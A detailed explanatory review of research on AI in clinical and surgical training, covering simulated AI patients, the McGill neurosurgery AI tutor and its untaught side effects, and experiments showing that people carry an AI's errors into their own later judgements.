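Deaths are too rare to reveal such faults quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 contacts is followed by a suicide, and that bad training raises this rate by a fifth. Across 42,000 contacts, about as many as in the ReflexAI study, the expected number of deaths would rise from 42 to about 50. But chance alone typically moves such a count by about √42, or 6.5, so the eight extra deaths could easily be mistaken for random variation.

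The usual formula for the number of contacts needed in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. For a rise in deaths from 0.1% to 0.12%, n is about 430,000. For a rise in failures to explore plan and intent from 20% to 24%, it is about 1,700. (Both numbers should be higher in practice, because contacts handled by the same responder tend to be alike.)

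Crisis lines also often don't learn what happened to a caller. According to GAO, the Veterans Crisis Line can't accurately count how many people contact it, because they may use different numbers. Its records for October 2022 to March 2024 list 316 suicides reported to the line. It classed eight as critical incidents, meaning that its own actions or failures had created a significant risk. Eight deaths are far too few to trace to one lesson in a training course. In July 2024 the line also withdrew its procedure for telling callers or their families about serious mistakes, and it had not replaced it when GAO reported, so families may not know there is anything to ask about.

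Crisis lines therefore have to look for the missed questions themselves. A large centre could gather about 1,700 suitable contacts per group, and it would need far fewer to detect a fault that doubled the failure rate.

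## Medical and psychology students who interview AI patients

A doctor who forgets to ask about allergies may prescribe a drug that makes the patient worse. Medical students therefore practise taking a history, which means asking about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and habits until they can suggest a diagnosis. Psychology students practise interviews that explore how a client's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. Both can now practise on an AI patient instead of an actor or a classmate.

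### Turning a language model into a patient

Developers of AI patients usually begin with a case file. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes three that a medical professor wrote for students in Guangzhou, China. One describes Wang Jianguo, a 52-year-old taxi driver with a perforated ulcer. He says at the start that his stomach feels as if someone stabbed it, but he mentions smoking a pack a day only if asked. The file also covers his temperament. He tries to help an empathetic doctor but gives short answers to a cold one.

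The simplest method is to give the model the patient's whole file and tell it to withhold most facts until the student asks. But a model that has all the facts can reveal one too early. *MedEasy* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI identifies what the student's question is about and another plays the patient, using the matching part of the file. The student sees examination and test results only after asking for them.

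An actor studies a similar file but also has a voice, a face and a body. Students find fault with actors too. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different*, interviewed 12 medical students who had practised with actors. One said that actors "answer too easily or become deliberately vague", which can turn an interview into a guessing game. Students also can't practise risky procedures on an actor.

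The same 12 students then sketched their ideal AI patient in three workshops. They cared less about natural conversation than about whether the simulation suited what they were practising, although the paper's title refers to a common complaint that AI patients speak fluently but lack emotional depth. They wanted separate modes for exams and everyday practice, optional hints, visible signs such as yellow skin, and patients with different temperaments. Their ideas shaped MedEasy, which another 12 students tried on two cases each. The second group liked being able to repeat a case but questioned the feedback criteria and found that some actions they wanted to take were missing. Neither study measured learning, so both are evidence only of what students want.

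### How AI patients talk

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* compares AI patients with people acting as patients. The researchers took transcripts of 21 practice interviews about breathing problems and had ten models answer the same 1,095 clinician questions.

| Measure | Human actors | AI patients |
|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 12.9 | 11.8 (GPT-4o) to 89.7 (Mixtral-8x7B) |
| Similarity in meaning between question and reply (1 = identical) | 0.60 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
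| Fillers and other interjections per reply | 1.12 | 0.48 to 0.96 |
| Emotionally neutral replies | 69% | about 51% on average |

Length is the easiest difference to fix, since two of the models already came close to the actors. All ten models also kept closer to the question than the actors did (second row), which may matter more for training because students would get less practice at steering a patient back to the point or noticing something important in a digression.

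The AI patients also expressed more fear, disgust and sadness than the actors did. These figures are rough, since a program judged emotion from the text. It labelled 13.5% of the actors' replies as disgust, perhaps because people with coughs talk about phlegm. The study also compared the AI with actors rather than real patients, and the clinician's questions were fixed in advance, so a strange answer from the AI could not change the next question.

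In *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* (2024), 20 medical students interviewed both an AI patient and trained volunteers by text without knowing which was which. They rated the AI as good as the volunteers or better on most measures. However, using text removed the advantage that a human actor gets from voice and face.

### Better interviews, but the same diagnoses

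Yang and colleagues tested whether practising with an AI patient makes students better interviewers. They randomly assigned 100 third-year medical students to two ways of studying the same two cases, and 95 finished. One group interviewed AI patients while an AI tutor, instructed not to reveal the diagnosis, gave hints such as a reminder to respond to the patient's distress. The other group read the case information on screen in stages, with no patient to question and no feedback. Everyone then interviewed, without help, an AI playing the taxi driver.

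The group with the AI tutor scored 71.8% in this exam, compared with 55.6% for the group that had only read the cases. It averaged 3.53 out of 5 for communication, compared with 2.64, and the share of students who expressed empathy was 31 percentage points higher. But 84% of the AI tutor group reached the right diagnosis, compared with 86% of the other group.

Yang and colleagues suggest that training may change how students conduct an interview before it improves their diagnoses. This is plausible, because students have to ask good questions before they can use the answers. But the trial tested them only once, so it can't show that better diagnoses would follow. Most students in both groups made the right diagnosis, which left little room for improvement. The groups were also small enough that the true effect on diagnosis could be anywhere from roughly 16 points worse to 12 points better.

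The exam also favoured the group with the AI tutor, because only those students had interviewed an AI patient before. They may have scored higher because they knew how to get information from one, even if the tutor's hints taught them nothing. A third group that practised with the AI patient but without the tutor would have helped to separate the effect of the hints from the effect of practice, and the software already has a mode for this. As in the 968-person empathy trial, an AI also marked students on some of what the AI tutor had encouraged. One kind sentence would probably earn credit for empathy.

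### When a convincing patient misleads

No case file covers every question. In the comparison of ten models, the model was instructed to "make up a relevant response" to some questions that the file could not answer. The sample file, for a woman with a long-standing cough, has such gaps for her age and vaccinations, so two students who ask about vaccines may hear different answers, and either could point towards the wrong illness. Students are unlikely to learn a false rule from these invented details, because the details vary. A fuller file also seems to prevent most of them. Three clinical experts checked 2,350 replies by the Guangzhou patients and found clear problems in about 0.68%, or roughly 16.

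A reply can match the case file and still be unrealistic. The Guangzhou patient with pancreatitis says his pain goes through to his back like a tightening belt and eases when he leans forward, which the file lists as typical signs of the disease. Students who practise only with such articulate patients may learn to wait for the key phrase. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), clinicians found a simulated patient more realistic when researchers told it to be vaguer about where a symptom was, what it felt like, when it began, how long it lasted and what made it worse.

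AI patients can also be too cooperative. El Sawah, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology*, asked 24 postgraduate students at the University of Kent to interview two AI clients for 10 to 12 minutes each. One was a text chatbot and the other an avatar with a voice and a moving face. One student said the chatbot "opened up a little bit quicker than a regular person".

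*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in simulated patients with depression. It tested seven models with two methods of building patients, one of them Roleplay-doh, from the team behind CARE. In human conversations, over 40% of patients stayed stuck on their problem throughout the first 16 turns. The simulated patients began moving on by about the third turn, and their mood improved in much the same way each time. The comparison is imperfect because the human conversations were acted or crowd-sourced, and an AI played the therapist for the simulated patients. But 20 mental health professionals largely agreed with the benchmark's ranking of the simulators. The method of building the patient mattered more than the size of the model, so a larger model alone probably won't solve the problem.

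A client who recovers this fast makes trainees seem more skilled than they are. One of the Kent students worried that with an AI they could "easily be convinced I'm a really good therapist" when the same approach might fail with a person. The ratings partly support this worry. On a scale from −2 to 2, students rated their own improvement at 0.58 after the chatbot and 1.21 after the avatar, although neither session included feedback. Both clients used the same language model, so the avatar's voice and face may have made students feel more skilled without improving their skills. El Sawah and colleagues did not test the students' skills.

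Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, propose a simulated patient played by a language model that receives each hidden fact only after the trainee has earned enough trust and met a condition attached to that fact. Trust rises when the trainee is considerate and falls when they are dismissive. Before each reply, a separate program chooses among 672 combinations of feeling, attitude, type of reply and strength, and the language model puts the choice into words. This design would address the suspected fault in CARE's patients, who had no instructions to respond to empathy, but the project has not yet reported results.

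### Making emotions change

Some of the Kent students found the AI clients' emotions mechanical, and one was disturbed when the avatar smiled at the wrong moments. In *EmoPatient*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) try to make emotion more lifelike in conversations with AI patients who have advanced cancer. After each exchange, an AI "director" rates the strength of the patient's feelings and the patient's self-control from 1 to 5. It then sets both levels for the next reply and adds a short note on tone. A patient who is losing control might speak in broken sentences, while a composed one might ask about the next step.

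When GPT-4o-mini played 20 patients, the director raised the average score for shock from 2.45 to 3.70 out of 5, and the average score for emotional breakdown from 2.00 to 3.52. A fixed instruction describing likely emotions raised these scores to only 3.03 and 2.72.

These scores measure how strongly each emotion appears, though the paper calls them emotional realism. Some real patients take bad news quietly and ask about treatment, but an AI patient that did the same would get the lowest score for shock. An AI also did the scoring, and *PatientAct* (2026), a paper on another simulated client, found AI judges inadequate where scoring required clinical judgement. The AI patients with breathing problems already showed more negative emotion than actors did, so adding distress won't necessarily make a patient more realistic.

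### Who gets which disease

A model that invents a patient must also assign an age, sex and race. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 36,000 American cases of 18 conditions and compared them with US health statistics. For a typical condition, OpenAI's o3-mini made the share of Black patients 44 percentage points too high and the share of women 27 points too low. For DeepSeek-R1, the errors were 31 and 23 points. Earlier research had found that the older GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients by 15 points, less than either newer model.

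DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in a sample of 20 cases suggests why. It mentioned that a disease was more common in some group without accounting for how much more common. If 60% of people with a disease are women and a model always picks the more likely sex, all the patients it creates with that disease will be women.

*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* reports that when GPT-4 generated 1,000 patients with heart failure, 901 were men, although men make up about half of real patients. A student who practised on ten such patients would have a 35% chance of never meeting a woman (0.9¹⁰), compared with about 0.1% if half the patients were women. GPT-4’s successor, GPT-4o, still included too many men in 73% of the heart conditions tested, by an average of 19 percentage points.

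The problem extends beyond American models and patients. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* examined 8,289 teaching cases from three Chinese models and found biases by sex, ethnicity, income and health insurance. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2025) asked two OpenAI models to generate 250 British patients each, and none of the patients were very young or elderly.

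These figures describe which patients a model generates, not how it portrays them. A teacher can correct the mix of patients by writing sex and race into the case files, but the model may still play a patient as a caricature. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), caregivers found a simulated person with Down syndrome factually accurate but relentlessly cheerful, a familiar stereotype. Researchers could measure such effects by changing only the patient's race or sex and comparing how the patient describes pain or responds to the doctor. The heart study swapped the patient's gender in otherwise identical cases, but it tested the model's diagnoses rather than its portrayal of patients.

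### Do students learn the stereotypes?

These studies show that the models produce stereotypes, but none shows that students pick them up from an AI patient. One Kent student feared that practising on an AI client with obsessive-compulsive disorder would mean "playing into stereotypes", and others had similar concerns about minority groups, but the study did not test what they learned. Their concerns are reasonable given the experiments on bias inheritance mentioned earlier.

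Stereotypes that trainees already hold can affect care. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which half of the White medical trainees sampled believed false claims about biological differences between Black and White people. Those beliefs predicted lower pain ratings and less accurate treatment recommendations for Black patients.

That research also supports the reply that human teaching stereotypes people too, since those trainees acquired false beliefs without an AI patient. Lee, Gilliland and colleagues (2022) warn in *Race, ethnicity, and gender representation in clinical case vignettes* that mentioning a patient's race without context can reinforce assumptions, while never mentioning it can keep students from seeing real differences in people's lives. The professor's three Guangzhou patients are all men, and the one with pancreatitis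 is a businessman who had been drinking at a business dinner. A fair test would therefore compare AI patients with the actors and written cases that a school already uses. Researchers could randomly assign students to each, then see whether they give different diagnoses to women and men with the same symptoms.

Schools can correct the mix of patients without waiting for that trial. An ordinary program can draw each patient's age, sex and ethnicity from health statistics before the language model starts. A teacher may also depart from the statistics on purpose, so that every student meets a woman with heart failure. Asking the model to be more inclusive is less dependable. The review *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* reports that such instructions may help, but that having a model prompt itself changed the racial mix without making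 it match reality.

Portrayal is harder to correct. *PatientAct* controls the demographic mix of its clients but acknowledges that this does not capture how people in different cultures experience and express distress. Louie and colleagues likewise say that CARE's patients mainly reflect Western mental health care, and suggest involving people who have lived through the problems being simulated. These people could also talk to the finished AI patient, as the caregivers did, and point out caricatures that a fact-check would miss.

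## Surgical trainees taught by an AI tutor

A trial of counselling practice can score only what the trainee wrote or said, but a surgical simulator records the movements of both hands 50 times a second, including those the coach never mentions. Using these records, researchers at McGill University in Montreal found that an AI tutor had changed a good deal besides what it taught.

Their tutor, the Virtual Operative Assistant, teaches medical students to remove a brain tumour in virtual reality. It is a program built for this one task rather than a larger language model. The student holds two handles that imitate the feel of real instruments. The dominant hand controls an aspirator, which sucks the tumour away, and the other hand controls forceps. The student tries to remove the whole tumour with as little bleeding and damage to healthy brain as possible.

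### Choosing what to teach

The simulator's records yield 270 measures of each operation, far too many to teach. To choose among them, the researchers consulted experts and used a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundary that best separates two groups. Here the groups were experts and novices, and four measures were enough to tell them apart:

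- how fast the simulated patient bleeds
- the greatest force the student applies with the forceps
- how far apart the student holds the tips of the two instruments
- how sharply the forceps accelerate

After each attempt, the tutor classifies the student as an expert or a novice on the first two measures, which concern safety. Only students who pass both go on to the other two. Students who fall short on a measure get recorded instruction on it, including a one-minute video of good and bad technique.

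Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, tested the tutor on 70 medical students. They randomly assigned 23 to the tutor, 24 to a human instructor and 23 to practice without feedback. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the two instructors, both senior neurosurgery trainees, watched remotely on a screen and followed a script. Each student did five practice operations of five minutes each, then a longer and more realistic one.

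Another AI system from the same laboratory, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), scored the operations from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). In the fifth practice operation, the tutor's students averaged 0.14, the instructors' students −0.62 and the students without feedback −0.56. The scoring favours the tutor, because the 4 measures it taught are among the 16 that ICEMS uses. Human experts rated videos of the realistic operation on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had taught the student. They gave the tutor's students 4.63, the instructors' students 4.40 and the students without feedback 3.86. These differences could be due to chance. The trial suggests that the tutor taught about as well as a trainee surgeon working remotely from a script. The tutor also saved about 53 hours of the instructors' time.

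### What else the students learned

In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) re-examined the records of the 23 students who had the tutor and the 23 who had no feedback. Their benchmark was 14 neurosurgeons who had performed the same simulated operation. They dropped 90 measures of how students suction blood, because the amount of bleeding varied so much, and compared each student's first and fifth attempts on the other 180.

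Among the coached students, 62 of the 180 measures changed significantly. Ten of those also changed among the controls, leaving 52 that changed only in the coached group. The paper describes all 52 as outside the curriculum.

The table shows six measures that the tutor did not teach. By the fifth attempt, the coached students scored lower than the controls on all of them. The surgeons' range is their average plus or minus one standard deviation.

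| Untaught measure | Gap between coached students and controls, as a share of the surgeons' average | Coached students compared with the surgeons' range |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of removing healthy tissue | 76% | Within it |
| Greatest distance between instruments | 97% | Within it |
| Greatest change in forceps force | 46% | Below it |
| Speed of the dominant hand | 48% | Below it |
| Acceleration of the dominant hand | 35% | Below it |
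| Rate of removing tumour | 32% | Below it |

Coached students damaged less healthy brain as they practised, while the controls damaged more. However, the coached students' dominant hands ended up slower than an expert's, although the tutor had given no instructions about their speed. Coached students also removed tumour more slowly than the controls, which leaves more tumour behind when there is a five-minute limit.

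The controls became faster at removing tumour with practice. The coached students did not, though they did not clearly slow down either, so coaching seems to have held back an improvement that practice alone would have brought. A trial without a control group would have missed this.

### Could chance explain it?

Fazlollahi and colleagues called a change significant if its p-value was below 0.05, and they did not correct for testing 180 measures. If nothing had really changed, about 9 measures (180 × 0.05) in each group would still have passed by chance. The coached group had 62, nearly seven times as many.

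The control group's ten changes are not directly comparable with the coached group's 62, because the paper looks for changes in the controls only among the 62 measures that changed in the coached group. Chance alone would produce about three changes among 62 measures (62 × 0.05), so practice without feedback probably changed some measures too.

This sum would be easier to interpret if the 180 measures were independent, but they are not. A student who slows down lowers the average speed, top speed and acceleration together. Many measures also appear twice, once for the whole operation and once for the time spent removing tumour. Correlation leaves the expected number of false alarms at nine but makes them more likely to occur together. If the measures fell into bundles that always changed together, for example, each bundle might have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and that alarm would affect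 every measure in the bundle.

| Invented grouping of the 180 measures | Expected false alarms | Chance of 60 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 9 | practically zero |
| 18 bundles of 10 | 9 | about 0.02% |
| 6 bundles of 30 | 9 | about 3% |
| 3 bundles of 60 | 9 | about 14% |

The real measures are not grouped this neatly, but the count of 62 is clearly weaker evidence than the comparison with an expected nine suggests. Even if the effect is real, the measures are correlated, so the 52 changes are probably not all separate side effects. They may come from a few changes in how students worked, such as moving more slowly and keeping the instruments together.

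Another problem with the number 52 is that it counts measures that changed significantly among coached students but not among controls, which doesn't show that they changed more among coached students. A measure with a p-value of 0.04 among coached students and 0.06 among controls would count, even if the two groups changed by almost the same amount. The rule also excludes some of the most important results. The rate of damage to healthy tissue changed significantly in both groups, in opposite directions, and the rate of tumour removal rose significantly only among controls, so neither should be among the 52.

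The direct comparisons between the two randomly assigned groups are much better evidence. At the fifth attempt, the differences in healthy-tissue damage, tumour removal and the dominant hand's speed and acceleration all had p-values below 0.001. Across 180 comparisons, an average of only 0.18 results would be that strong by chance alone. The side effects are therefore very probably real, although nobody can say how many separate ones there were.

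### Why coaching four measures moved others

The support vector machine identified experts by signs of expertise, which need not be causes of it. An expert surgeon may press gently because they know where the tumour ends, but a student can copy the gentle pressure without knowing this.

Four measures can be enough to recognise an expert because experts usually have the other skills too. A surgeon who controls bleeding and keeps the instruments close together is usually also quick at removing tumour, so measuring speed as well adds little to a program that sorts people into two groups. But students coached on only those four measures can meet the standard for each and still lack the other skills that experts usually have.

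The tutor instructed students to reduce bleeding, force, acceleration and the distance between the instruments. Moving slowly and cautiously helps with most of these, and none of the four measures rewards removing more tumour, so a student who slowed down was responding sensibly to the tutor's instructions.

Fazlollahi and colleagues offer two explanations of their own. Because the tutor gave feedback only after each attempt, students may have applied its advice to "use less force" throughout the next operation, not just when they had pressed too hard. Also, all four measures depend on the non-dominant hand, so concentrating on that hand may have altered how the other one moved. The demonstration videos could explain some of the untaught improvements, since students may have copied more than the narrator mentioned, but not why students became less like the experts. The study did not test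 any of these explanations. Researchers could test them by adding the amount of tumour removed as a fifth measure for half the students and seeing whether the slowness disappears.

Choosing measures this way also leaves out anything that experts and novices do equally well, however essential, because it cannot help to separate them. *Continuous monitoring of surgical bimanual expertise using deep neural networks* (2022), which describes ICEMS, notes that experts share some features of their performance with less skilled people. The developers therefore trained ICEMS to pick out what is specific to experts. This makes sense for measuring expertise, but a tutor built on the same features is not set up to protect good habits that novices already have.

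### Was slower worse?

The blinded experts in the 2022 trial rated the tutor's students 1.35 points higher than the controls for economy of movement on the seven-point scale. Fazlollahi and colleagues take this as a sign that single measures can be misleading, because skill depends on how the measures combine. For example, a slow, direct movement may look more economical than a fast one that wanders.

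However, the experts watched the realistic operation, while the 2023 analysis used the practice operations, so the two results may describe different behaviour. The rating scale may also miss the problem, because a trainee can handle the instruments correctly and still leave too much tumour behind. Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* that both this scale and ICEMS mainly assess how trainees handle the instruments.

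Working slowly and safely is arguably the right way for a first-year student to begin, since speed can come later and a surgeon can't replace healthy brain tissue once it is removed. The slowness would matter more if it lasted, and Fazlollahi and colleagues say that only long-term studies can show whether such coaching delays mastery. Surgeons are the ones to judge whether the added safety is worth the lost speed, but they can do so only if somebody has measured what the students lost.

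The 968-person empathy trial could not detect this kind of trade-off because it scored only the behaviours that the coach taught. The surgical simulator recorded enough to reveal side effects, so finding them there may not mean that surgery is more prone to them than counselling.

### Human instructors return

Yilmaz and colleagues ran a fairer comparison of AI and human teaching. ICEMS now taught students during the operation, giving spoken feedback whenever a student strayed more than one standard deviation from the expert level for at least a second. Human instructors stood beside their students and could demonstrate a technique. A third group received feedback only between attempts. The 97 medical students each did five practice operations and a realistic one.

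The AI's students scored 0.33 points higher than the instructors' students on the last practice operation, by ICEMS's own scoring. The three groups did not differ reliably on that score in the realistic operation, which they did without help. Blinded experts rated the AI's students and the instructors' students about the same (4.30 and 4.11), but these ratings are shaky because the two experts barely agreed on exact scores (a kappa of 0.02). Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that ICEMS's score and the expert rating may be interchangeable, but the correlation between them was only 0.22, so one explains about 5% of the variation in the other.

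Human teaching also had an unwanted effect. Students with an instructor pressed harder with the forceps than they had at the start, and ICEMS rated them as more likely to injure healthy tissue. The instructors could not see how much force a student was using, so they could not correct it. Fazlollahi and colleagues had said that this trial would show whether coaching during the operation has side effects like those of the earlier tutor. That question remains open because the published results cover only the five measures that ICEMS taught and leave out the many others.

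If instructors can't see force and the AI doesn't understand the operation, it makes sense to combine them. *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of telling 87 medical students about the errors ICEMS detected.

| Who gave the feedback | ICEMS score, fifth practice compared with AI voice | Sixth practice, without help | Average score, realistic operation without help |
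|---|---|---|---|
| AI voice | – | No reliable difference | −0.35 |
| Human reading out the AI's words | +0.23 | No reliable difference | −0.32 |
| Human responding to the AI's alerts in their own words | +0.26 | No reliable difference | −0.14 |

In the realistic operation, students whose instructor could choose the words did better than both other groups, though their advantage over students with scripted instructors only just reached significance (p = 0.049). They also had lower scores for the risk of bleeding and injury than students taught by the AI voice. They found the training harder and felt more negative emotions, such as frustration, afterwards.

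This is encouraging, but a single neurosurgery trainee taught everyone in the best group, and two others read out the script, so the advantage may come from one good teacher rather than the method. The trial also had no group whose instructor worked without the AI's alerts, so although it can show that adding a human improves on the AI alone, it can't show that the AI adds anything to human teaching. Giglio and colleagues cite an earlier trial from their laboratory in which students improved further when AI feedback followed human teaching, which is some evidence that the AI does help.

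In *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, a commentary published with the trial, Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman (2025) conclude that delivery matters as much as accuracy. They write that the scripted instructors' students outperformed the AI's students in both the fifth practice and the realistic operation. But the trial reports no significant difference between those two groups in the realistic operation, so a human voice alone may help students only while the instructor is speaking.

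### What the trials show together

*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) combined four trials with 268 participants, including the McGill trials of 2022, 2024 and 2025. AI tutoring had an average advantage of 0.25 points on ICEMS scores, which could easily be due to chance. Without the 2022 trial, the difference was zero. The AI probably did so well in that trial partly because the comparison group received scripted teaching over a screen.

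Experts rated students taught by AI 0.20 points higher on a seven-point scale. About 80% of the weight in that result came from a 2019 pilot study of suturing in Taiwan, by Yang and Shulruf, which Hanna and colleagues judged to have a high risk of bias. That study tested AI practice as an addition to human teaching, not a replacement for it. Leaving out any one study made the advantage statistically insignificant. Students taught by AI reported spending more effort on understanding the instructions, as opposed to the surgery.

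Another review, *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (2026), pooled three trials with 281 medical students and also found no significant difference in technical performance. Hanna and colleagues favour combining AI and human teaching, but say that this too needs proper testing. The evidence supports their caution. Students taught by an AI tutor can score about as well in one simulator session as those taught by a human instructor, which is useful where instructors are scarce, but similar average scores do not mean that the two groups learned the same things.

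### From the simulator to the patient

None of the McGill trials followed students into an operating theatre. The students were beginners, most of them years away from operating on anyone. Each of the two later trials lasted a single 90-minute session. Giglio and colleagues say that studies using animal tissue are in development.

The closest evidence is a Chinese trial in gallbladder surgery, which Hanna and colleagues describe. It tested SmartCoach, a program that analyses a video of an operation and produces a report for a coaching session. Eighteen novice surgeons each performed five supervised operations on real patients. Those who had 30-minute coaching sessions based on the AI's reports improved more in performance and safety than those who studied on their own. The trial shows that AI-assisted coaching can change how surgeons operate on patients, but the comparison group had no coaching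 sessions, so the benefit may have come from the coaching rather than the AI.

Evidence elsewhere is weaker. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced microsurgical training* (Jamel, Jameel and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies of AI in training for operations under a microscope, none with more than 50 participants. It rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and the studies mostly measured performance on simulators.

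Habits learned on a simulator can probably carry over to surgery on patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues, 2026) cites randomised trials from before the current wave of AI in which virtual-reality practice improved performance in real operations. It also warns that a system's ability to tell experts from novices does not show that its feedback makes anyone operate better. If simulator habits do carry over, McGill's students could bring both their care with healthy tissue and their slow hand movements into the operating theatre. An instructor there would probably notice the slowness and could correct it. A trainee who handled the instruments well but left some tumour behind would be harder to spot, especially for an instructor who relied on the same scores as the tutor.

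## What stays after the AI is gone: copied errors and lost skill

McGill's tutor had unintended effects on surgical habits. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, seems to have learned from an AI that wasn't built to teach. She sees up to 100 children a month with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that can be a sign of a blocked urinary tract. She reads their ultrasound images and helps decide which children need an invasive nuclear scan.

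SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes how Rickard also oversaw a model that predicts how severe such cases are. The model was in a silent trial, so it ran on real patients' data but its predictions were not used in their care. Even so, Rickard found she could predict how it would classify an image. Over three years, the share of children she sent for scans fell from 80% to 58%.

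The hospital's team published the case in the journal NEJM AI in 2024 and called the effect "induced belief revision". It has two forms. Data-induced belief revision comes from collecting and labelling the data, since someone who labels hundreds of images may develop an unconscious sense of what matters in them. Model-induced belief revision, the only form that can pass on the model's own mistakes, comes from repeatedly seeing the model's inputs and outputs until the clinician can predict its answer for a new patient.

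The team judged the change beneficial because Rickard read ultrasounds more efficiently and fewer children had an invasive scan. That judgement depends on whether the children who avoided the scan had blockages that needed surgery, and the hospital's account doesn't include the number of missed blockages.

SickKids calls the change a "direct result" of Rickard's exposure to the model and says nothing else in her practice had changed, but one clinician's record can't prove this. Rickard may have seen more than 3,000 children in those three years, and that much experience could make anyone more selective about scans. Her patients may also have become less severely ill on average. To separate these explanations, the hospital would have needed to compare her with colleagues who saw similar children over the same period without seeing the model's predictions.

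If the model did change her decisions, it also undermined the silent trial, which is supposed to leave care unchanged. A later comparison of care with and without the AI would be misleading if the clinicians working without it had already picked up its way of judging. The team therefore suggests limiting how much a model under test can influence a clinician, especially when one person provides most of the care.

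### Copying a biased AI

Experiments can test what the SickKids case only suggests. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave people a task that imitated medical diagnosis. Each invented tissue sample was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants had to mark a sample positive for the fictitious "Lindsay Syndrome" if it had more dark cells than light ones, and the other half if it had more light cells. They practised first, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not apply the rule.

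Some participants then saw a label above each sample, "positive" or "negative", which they believed came from an AI. In the first two experiments, the label was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The first ten labels were all correct, so participants had time to start trusting the AI before it made a mistake.

The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only whether people followed the bad advice. The second, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples that everyone classified without the AI. In the third, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, and the order of the two sets was random. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

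| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1: with AI | 22% | – |
| 1: without AI | 7% | – |
| 2: with AI, then without | 35% | 18% |
| 2: without AI throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3: with AI, then without | 37% | 33% |
| 3: without AI, then with | 7% | 37% |

(The paper's own table gives slightly lower figures for the first experiment, 19% and 6%.)

In the second experiment, people who had used the AI still made more than three times as many of its errors as people who had never seen it. In the third, switching the AI off made no reliable difference to participants' errors. The errors may have persisted more strongly in the third experiment because participants saw the AI make its mistake on a larger share of samples (10 of 40 instead of 10 of 60).

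Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. Participants may have stopped looking closely at the samples and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels. Their answers on five samples that were exactly half dark and half light support the second explanation. The AI had never labelled such samples, and the instructions did not cover them. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 2.91 of the five, on average, in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.15 among those who had not. In the third, the figures were 3.72 and 2.65. Inattention alone would have made the answers more random, but they leaned towards the AI's mistake.

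Noticing that the AI made mistakes did not protect people from copying it. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, as did 81% of all participants in the third. Working alone first did not prevent people from following the AI later either, as the last row of the table shows. A training course that teaches the skill before introducing the AI may still need other safeguards. The experiment doesn't show whether the people who worked alone first would have kept the bias afterwards, because it ended while they still had the AI's advice.

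The experiments don't support the paper's conclusion that biased advice can influence people "in the long term", because the unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one. Someone who repeats a mistake for a few minutes may not repeat it next week, particularly if a supervisor or a patient's recovery shows that it was wrong. However, these participants knew the correct rule and could see the evidence. A novice counsellor has no such rule for deciding whether a reply was empathetic, and so has less basis for questioning the AI's opinion.

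### Whether a warning helps

An obvious remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this with nearly the same task. The first experiment included 175 university students and the other two included 441 people recruited online, none of them selected for medical expertise.

In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The two statements are equivalent and close to the AI's actual error rate of 16.7%. The second experiment used a general warning that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment repeated the second and added a group who read the warning but never used the AI.

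| Experiment and group | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

As before, the percentages cover only the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. (The last group did the same two phases without it.)

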